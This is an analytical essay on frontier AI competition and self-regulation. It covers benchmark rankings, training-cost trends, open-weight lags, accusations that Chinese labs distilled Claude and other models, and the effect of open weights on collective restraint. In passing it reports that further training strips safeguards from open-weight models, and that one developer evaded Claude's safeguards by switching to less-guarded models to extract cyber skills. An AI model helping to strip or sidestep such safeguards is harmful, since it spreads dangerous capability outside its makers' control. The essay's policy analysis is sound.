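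Google wasn't among the six. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked it seventh, behind Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Zhipu, but ten weeks later it was third. A pact that covered every developer within six points in July would have left out Google, and one drawn up in November by the same rule would have left out Moonshot and xAI. Leads at the top are also brief. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed first on the ECI for about a year, but that no model since has led for much more than three months.

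The choice of tests matters almost as much as the distance. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index in October, with 60 percent of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, it reported that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models had widened from 3 points to 12, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and the leader at 58. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are. If so, the field in July was less crowded than it appeared.

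Other rankings put the companies in a different order. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which compares models on tasks from 44 occupations, the best models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot scored too closely to rank one above another. Alibaba and DeepSeek also ranked above Google. In blind votes by users of the Arena website, Google held the top three places, Meta was fourth and Anthropic seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked 22nd, but the standard formula for such ratings implies that voters would prefer the top model to it only 56 percent of the time.

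Arena's votes are fairly relevant to antitrust because they show which answers people like, and they suggest that dozens of models are near substitutes for ordinary conversation. Hard science and coding tests are more relevant to harm, because a model that users like almost as much as the leader may still be unable to find a serious software flaw that the leader finds. Even a general index can mislead when assessing harm. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, so a pact about one dangerous skill should use tests of that skill.

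### Investors, suppliers and independence

Google is a major investor in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and supplies much of its computing power. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, and a month later Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic too. In China, Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of Moonshot, whose Kimi models compete with Alibaba's Qwen.

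The HHI can change a great deal depending on whether companies with these ties are counted separately or as one. If the three developers within six points of the lead in November are given equal shares, the HHI is 3,333. Counting Google and Anthropic as one company raises it to 5,556.

When assessing collective restraint, it makes sense to count two companies as one if either can stop the other from training or releasing a model. By that rule, Google and Google DeepMind are one company, as are SpaceX and xAI, but Google and Anthropic are two. Google's stake in Anthropic was about 14 percent in early 2025 and came with no votes or board seat, and Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

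Microsoft and OpenAI are a harder case. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only shortly before announcing it publicly. Within days, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed, and OpenAI reinstated him. Microsoft couldn't prevent the dismissal, but it helped reverse it. An investor with that leverage doesn't control a developer's releases, but it could make an unpopular pause very hard to sustain.

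Financial ties also change each company's incentive to hold back. Investment in a rival should reduce what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because the investor gains something when the rival wins. A 14 percent stake does this only slightly, since 86 cents of every dollar the rival gains still goes to others. Cloud contracts probably matter more, and they discourage restraint. Amazon earns money when Anthropic trains larger models, so it would lose sales during a pause. OpenAI promised in 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services over several years, and a developer with such commitments must keep paying for computing power while it holds back. These ties leave the number of independent developers about the same but make stopping more expensive for each of them.

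### Which definition for which restraint

For a pact on training, the relevant group is everyone who could start a run of the forbidden size. Starting one takes computing power, money and skilled staff, but not customers. A threshold based on the number of computing operations works well here because large runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can partly track. But the threshold has to be near the current frontier. The EU's figure of 10^25 operations would include companies whose models are years behind and whose restraint would achieve nothing.

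For a pact to delay release, the relevant measure is how far each developer is behind the frontier, and the length of the delay sets the cut-off. If the frontier moves 14 ECI points a year, a developer 3.5 points behind could match today's best model within three months, and one 7 points behind could do so within six. A short delay might therefore need only Anthropic and OpenAI, while a six-month delay would also need Google. A 15-month delay would also need xAI, judging by its July model, and several Chinese developers. Premise two therefore holds quite well for short delays but badly for long ones.

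For misuse safeguards, the market should include every developer whose models exceed a fixed level of danger, however far they are behind the leading developer. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better one comes out. The group that has to adopt the safeguards therefore grows with every developer that passes the danger level, and any open-weight model above that level stays in circulation. Market share is almost irrelevant, because an attacker needs only one model and will look for the least guarded.

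Usage is the right measure for harms that build up across many ordinary conversations, such as bad medical advice or chatbots that encourage self-harm. If companies with 90 percent of users adopt a good safeguard, they prevent about 90 percent of the harm, and a small company that doesn't adopt it does little damage. The HHI of usage or revenue is close to the right number only for this kind of restraint.

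## Falling training costs and the followers' lag

The third premise of the case for self-regulation is that the number of frontier AI developers will stay small for long enough for self-regulation to work. The rising cost of training each year's best model supports this premise, since fewer companies can try. But matching the previous year's best model gets cheaper every year, which weakens the premise by letting more companies do it.

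### What a fixed level costs, and what the frontier costs

Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. They also cite research on image recognition, where better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over two years, algorithms improving at that rate would cut the computation by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, and cheaper chips would halve the price of the remaining computation. The same accuracy would then cost about a thirteenth as much, falling by a factor of roughly 3.6 each year.

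Actual training costs fit this rate fairly well. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it had matched GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, or about $460,000. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. Costs fell about 3.2-fold a year in the first example and 3.8-fold in the second. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, since two of the three rates come from image recognition and the third from a company describing its own work. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen.

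The cost of training the best model has risen about as fast as the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has fallen. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about 22 times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier, a rise of 2.8-fold a year. Frontier developers now rarely publish the cost of a single model, but their total spending on computing is still rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company's total spending overstates the cost of one model, but staying at the frontier requires paying for more than one.

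### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling training costs needn't erode the leaders' advantage, because every developer, including the leader, gets more performance for its money. They treat a model's performance as a function of investment in computing power, p = f(i), where f improves over time. As it improves, a given p requires a smaller i, which they call the access effect, and a given i produces a higher p, which they call the performance effect.

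Suppose costs fall tenfold every two years, as GPT-3's did, and a model that can break into well-defended networks costs $1 billion to train today. A developer with $1 billion can train it now, one with $100 million in two years, and one with $10 million in four. But by the time the second developer can train it, the first can afford a model that would cost $10 billion today, so the leader is as far ahead as before even though the capability has spread.

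Pilz and colleagues expected real leaders to do even better, because they increase spending faster than others, keep their best algorithms secret and sometimes design their own chips. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

The main exception is a task on which performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves performance and followers catch up. Some harmful uses could have a ceiling too, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. Some dangerous models may also not need a large budget. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a protein-prediction system of a kind that could help someone design a bioweapon, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3.

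Estimates that Epoch AI publishes alongside its capability scores make it possible to check both effects.

| Model | Release | Training computation (10^24 operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
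| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

DeepSeek illustrates the performance effect, having gained four points between May and December 2025 on almost the same amount of computation. Kimi K2.5 illustrates the access effect, since it came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computation. Spending more on computation didn't guarantee a lead, as xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower, though Epoch AI calls its estimates for those two models speculative.

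Kimi K2.5 caught up faster than falling training costs alone can explain. If costs fall tenfold in two years, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about two years behind, but Kimi K2.5's scores were only six months behind. Either the scores overstate how close followers are or something besides the general fall in costs is helping them, and probably both are true.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether such help could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect followers to invent better algorithms faster than leaders, because testing ideas takes computing power and leaders can pay researchers more.

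Followers gain more by copying leaders. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a follower that understood a rival's method on release day might still need three months for a new training run, and leaders copy followers' published work too. Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, probably saves the most. Epoch AI doubts that all of this covers the full tenfold gap, but acknowledges that the evidence is thin.

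R1 seemed to confirm Caputo's worry that reasoning models would let many more companies reach the frontier. Interconnects, a newsletter on open-weight models, attributes R1's success to an unusually quick switch to reasoning models, but attributes the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 to scaling up known ingredients. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). So the cost of following closely also seems to be rising.

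### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said that training V3, the model from which it built R1, took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. It assumed a rent of $2 an hour, which put the cost at just under $5.6 million. This figure covered the final training run and, as DeepSeek stated, excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost about $294,000.

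Many people nevertheless took $5.6 million to be the whole cost of matching OpenAI. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

The figure was closer to the existing trend than the reaction suggested. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train in 2023 and costs fell 3.6-fold a year, a model of its quality would have cost about $8 million two years later. V3 was better than GPT-4 and cost somewhat less than that, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but not dramatically. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took roughly a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the o1 figure involves a lot of guesswork. It considers many claims about how cheap R1 was overstated.

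For a company considering entry, the costs that DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million figure for V3 matter more than the ones it included. Developers spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI, and even MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A newcomer with $5.6 million and no earlier experiments to draw on could not have trained V3.

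Spending rose after the scare. Mantell and Stewart report that by June 2026 the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's similar H100 chips. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $5.6 million on computing, the cost of DeepSeek's training run, about every 75 minutes. It is unfair to Anthropic to compare one training run with a whole company's computing bill, but investors made much the same comparison in January 2025. The performance effect would also lead one to expect the increase in spending, since the companies with the most money have more reason to spend it when a dollar of training buys more.

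### How far behind the followers are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated these lags from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Each lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score of 337 at the start of September, and Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's 323 in June.

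A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier flagship models were also about two to six months behind at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 at 71 days, Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

The calculation also measures only the backward-looking gap. scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to match today's leader. The forward-looking gap can be much longer if the leader has just made a big jump, and nobody can measure it until the follower catches up. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on the day of Raschka's comparison, 31 points above Kimi.

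Averages over several releases are steadier. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and later measured four months for early 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses a different method and finds a lag of 4.4 months. It draws on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can at the same date.

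The choice of tests can change a single model's measured lag by months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. SemiAnalysis found V3 almost level with GPT-4o, then about seven months old, on a composite of four tests.

These figures all cover open-weight models, and a follower that keeps its weights private may be closer to the frontier. In April 2026 Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the same month, scored 152, which Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI gives wide margins of error for these scores, so the lags are approximate.

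Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, has a score that closed models reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers the previous generation and puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

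The Decoder reports that on AISI's 70 narrow tasks, in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from about four months earlier. The lag was longer in AISI's other kind of test, in which models had to work through a simulated network by themselves. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

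*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) measures how long one ability took to spread instead of comparing overall scores. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish by itself. About five months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could do the same. Fasano and colleagues published the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their five-month figure is close to those from AISI and Epoch AI.

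### What the scores leave out

There is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or very similar ones, even unintentionally. Tests that use unfamiliar tasks partly avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

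Old tests also make the gap look smaller. A leader that already answers 95 percent of the questions correctly has little room to improve, so a follower can match its score while remaining well behind on harder work. SemiAnalysis deals with this by comparing models era by era, using tests suited to each era.

Unreleased models also add to the lag. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A leader that uses a model internally for two months before release is two months further ahead than the gap between public releases, unless followers hold their own models back for as long.

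That private lead could grow if leaders use their best models to build the next ones. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Globaia points out that METR's estimate is subjective and covers only one company, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

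Closed developers also see how people use their models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on users' feedback as a way for them to pull ahead. A developer whose models run on other people's computers gets much less of that feedback.

If progress sped up, followers could stay the same number of months behind the leaders while the gap in what their models can do grew much wider. At the usual pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a follower four months behind trails by about five points. At twice that pace, it would trail by more than nine points, which is more than the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

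Some evidence suggests that the lag is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Such forecasts deserve caution. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based the prediction in its title on a chart of the gap between open and closed models, but on that date the best open-weight model was the one that Raschka put 93 days behind.

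### Where the field is widening

The number of developers is growing much more clearly just behind the frontier than at it. Interconnects describes four substantive providers of closed models and a much larger, fiercely competitive group of open-weight developers. The group near the top of the Artificial Analysis index didn't grow between July and November 2026. Moonshot joined it briefly, and needed the largest open-weight model released up to that time to do so.

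A lead of a few months is long enough for some kinds of restraint. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. Pilz and colleagues recommend preparing in this way between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread. A pact among the leaders to withhold a capability for a year is much less promising, because even the longest current estimate of the followers' lag is only eight to ten months.

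However, followers might slow down if the leaders did. They catch up several times faster than falling costs alone would allow, seemingly in part because they can copy the leaders' methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. If the leaders declined to train a more capable model, followers would have nothing to copy at that level. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' budget might then need closer to two years than four months to reach it. How long a pause could last depends on how much of the followers' speed comes from the leaders' work.

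## Distillation and open weights as routes to catching up

Followers can train a model on the outputs of a leader's stronger model, which is called distillation, or start from weights that another developer has published. Both routes save time and money. If the leaders jointly stop advancing, followers that rely on distillation may stall too, but published weights will remain available.

### From a teacher's probabilities to its text

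A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In the classical form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. Training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the teacher continues "The patient has a" with "fever" 60 percent of the time, "cough" 30 percent and "rash" 10 percent. The student learns all three figures from a single example.

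A rival that pays for access to a model usually sees only the text the model generates. If the teacher outputs "fever", the rival can train its student to predict that word, with a loss of −log q(fever). The teacher picks "fever" 60 percent of the time, so over many samples the average loss is the same as in the formula above. The student can therefore learn the same information from text, but it needs many more examples.

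RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* notes that people now use "distillation" for any training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects prefers the term "synthetic data". Classical distillation, which trains on the stronger model's token probabilities, is becoming harder to apply to the leaders' models. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) found that OpenAI was the only developer still returning these probabilities for its newest models.

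### Which abilities transfer

A student model learns much more from worked solutions than from answers alone, at least on easy problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3 percent. The gap was much smaller on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where accuracy was between 12 and 16 percent after training on full solutions and 11 percent after training on answers alone. A model this small probably can't follow difficult reasoning, however well the teacher model explains it.

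Hiding a model's reasoning only partly protects its developer against distillation. The same experiments found that summaries of the reasoning still helped the student, though less than the full version. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) taught small models multi-step tasks, such as planning a trip, from frontier models whose reasoning was hidden. In most of its tests, the method did better than standard training on the full reasoning.

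Safeguards transfer poorly through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges barely mention those subjects. The student gains general reasoning ability without the protections around the original. Anthropic hasn't published the experiments behind this claim, but it is plausible because much of what stops misuse of Claude is separate software that screens requests.

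Safeguards meant to stop criminals can also limit what a rival copies from a model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results.

### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Google reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4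 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000.

The figures then grew quickly. In a letter to lawmakers that Lawfare describes, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Its September report accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
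|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two relied at least partly on intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect such records.

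These numbers are a poor measure of how much the developers learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. It says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but doesn't say how many. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant, for example to help build its training systems. On the other hand, Anthropic can't count conversations a developer bought from a reseller, or anything taken from OpenAI or Google.

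The US government made a stronger claim in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August. The agencies may have meant later updates of the two models, in which case the list does little to explain how R1 first came so close to the leaders.

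Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the sharpest dispute. Days after its release in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the charge and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about five weeks when K3 came out, so its outputs could probably have influenced only the last stages of training.

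By the end of September, OpenAI had accused people associated with Moonshot of extracting its models' reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection to Moonshot.

The companies have said little. The three that Anthropic accused in February hadn't responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment in June. China's Commerce Ministry has responded on their behalf. In July it rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in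 September the ministry called the US advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures.

The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own models. But that doesn't address the more specific allegation of fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Anthropic says it traced some of the February accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. It hasn't published the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. I still think it is much more likely than not that large-scale copying took place, though it is far less clear how much the copying helped.

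### How much it contributed

Anthropic wrote in February that its Chinese rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's advisory quantifies distillation's role in China's AI sector.

The volumes were large enough to matter. OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts, according to RLHF Book. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February count were nearly three times that number, and DeepSeek's 150,000 were about an eighth. But a developer with enough data to train a capable reasoning model didn't necessarily need it, especially since OpenThoughts 3 is free.

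Some outside observers think people exaggerate the effect of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that frontier models' outputs are excellent for starting a model off on reasoning, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing them wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese developers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback, worse for independent developers than for large technology companies with their own data. Both are informed opinions without published measurements to support them, so they are about as uncertain as Anthropic's claim.

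The most direct test of distillation's effect would be to train the same model with and without the leaders' outputs. A follower could run this test at small scale but would have little reason to publish the result.

### What leaders do about it

Leading developers try to detect distillers and make the outputs less useful to them. Anthropic looks for patterns typical of extraction, bans the accounts responsible and asks some customers to prove their identity. Claude also returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers.

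Defences against distillation are not yet reliable. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another group. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the defences as being at an early stage and argues that claims about altered outputs mean little unless researchers specify what the attacker can do, including how many requests it can make.

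A leader's protection against distillation also depends on its rivals' safeguards. After failing with Fable, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Followers can therefore keep distilling as long as one leader has poor defences. This gives the leaders a good reason to cooperate, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. Cooperating on this is easier than agreeing to delay products, because no developer has to give up a legitimate customer.

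Some defences against distillation make outside oversight harder. For example, withdrawing token probabilities deprives independent researchers of data they use to study how a model behaves. If developers ever agreed to restrain themselves, their auditors might want the information that developers now hide from competitors.

### What open weights add

Open weights let a newcomer skip most of the expensive work. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier, and anyone who can rent enough chips can start from there. Just running such a model takes a modest number of chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, which would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that is $36 an hour. Retraining the model costs more, but far less than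 building it from nothing.

A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. If Anthropic discovers that Claude helps with a new kind of attack, it can change the model or suspend access the same day. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that further training can remove the safeguards inside a model, and that rules enforced through large cloud companies don't reach people who run a model elsewhere. A model's abilities can also grow after release, when users give it better tools or more computing time per question, so a developer may have to judge a permanent release before anyone knows what the model can do.

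Open-weight models are also good sources for distillation. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that they may even be easier to distil from than closed models, because developers can modify them. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the later training of its model Inkling. That was lawful, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid rivals to use their outputs this way. If Kimi had been trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's ability would have reached an American competitor through a Chinese one, a route that better defences at Anthropic wouldn't close.

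### Open release and collective restraint

The main argument against open release is that it lets one developer decide for everyone. Suppose five developers agree to withhold a dangerous capability and a sixth publishes a model that has it. The five can't undo the release by persuading the sixth to join the agreement. Every company that downloads the model could then offer the capability outside the agreement, including many that could never have trained the model themselves.

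Supporters of open weights reply that relying on a few companies to show restraint also gives those companies control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Financial Times that restricting frontier models would concentrate power, and called a ban on Chinese models "not an effective solution". Meta has a commercial interest in this argument as a challenger to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it keeps some of its own models closed. The worry about concentrated power is still reasonable, since the car makers and cigarette companies used their cooperation against the public.

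Open release could even make restraint easier in two ways. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model themselves instead of relying on its developer's account. And if everyone soon gets a capability for free, the first company to build it gains less, which should weaken the incentive to race. I doubt the second effect is strong, because the leaders earn most of their money from abilities that open-weight models don't have yet. Competition from free models just behind them may push them to move faster.

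The damage an open release does to a pact depends on how long the pact is meant to last. Closing the weights wouldn't remove the problem, because a follower with a closed model can still sell the capability. Ansari cites Gomes's conclusion that restricting open weights without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

### Which followers would slow down

If the leaders stopped training but kept selling their current models, a follower that relied on distillation could copy them until it caught up, and would then stall. A follower with strong research of its own would keep improving and overtake the leaders. Distillation therefore makes a pause safer only in that some followers would stall near the leaders' level instead of passing it. If the leaders also withheld their newest models, those followers would stall at a lower level, but the leaders would lose the revenue from those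 models.

Anthropic never sold Claude Mythos Preview to the general public and has seen no attempt to distil it, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched its ability to build sophisticated cyberattack tools about five months later. Withholding one model didn't stop the ability from spreading. But Zhipu had been training on another American developer's best model in the meantime, so this doesn't show what would happen if all the leading developers withheld their best models.

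The evidence of dependence is strongest for MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, so it presumably cares a great deal about having the latest teacher model. MiniMax also has little computing power to make up for losing one.

Moonshot and Zhipu are harder to judge. Both copied on a large scale, and Interconnected expects a cut-off to hurt independent companies like them most. But Moonshot also trained the largest open-weight model of its time, which took engineering that distillation can't supply. I expect both would slow noticeably without the leaders' outputs, but not stop.

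DeepSeek has the best claim to independence from the leading developers. It reported that R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, learned to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without worked examples from another model. But OpenAI had already shown that the approach could succeed, and ChatGPT may have generated some of the web text used to train R1-Zero. DeepSeek's heavy use of Claude in July 2026 suggests it may rely on the leaders more now than it did when it trained R1-Zero.

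Alibaba made by far the most requests but probably isn't the most dependent, since it has its own cloud business, data and research staff. Copying Claude could be an inexpensive addition to work it would have done anyway. Xiaomi also has plenty of data from its devices. The American followers are the least likely to stall. The disclosures by Anthropic and the US agencies don't accuse Meta or xAI of copying, and xAI used far more computation for Grok 4 than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-5.

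All of these developers also rely on the leaders to show which research directions work, and access controls cannot prevent this. Epoch AI observes that the companies with the most computing power developed many of the field's main innovations, including reasoning models. Followers learn from the leaders' publications, and even from an announcement without technical details they can learn which approach is worth funding. A pause would cut off this guidance too, so it might slow even a developer that has never used distillation.

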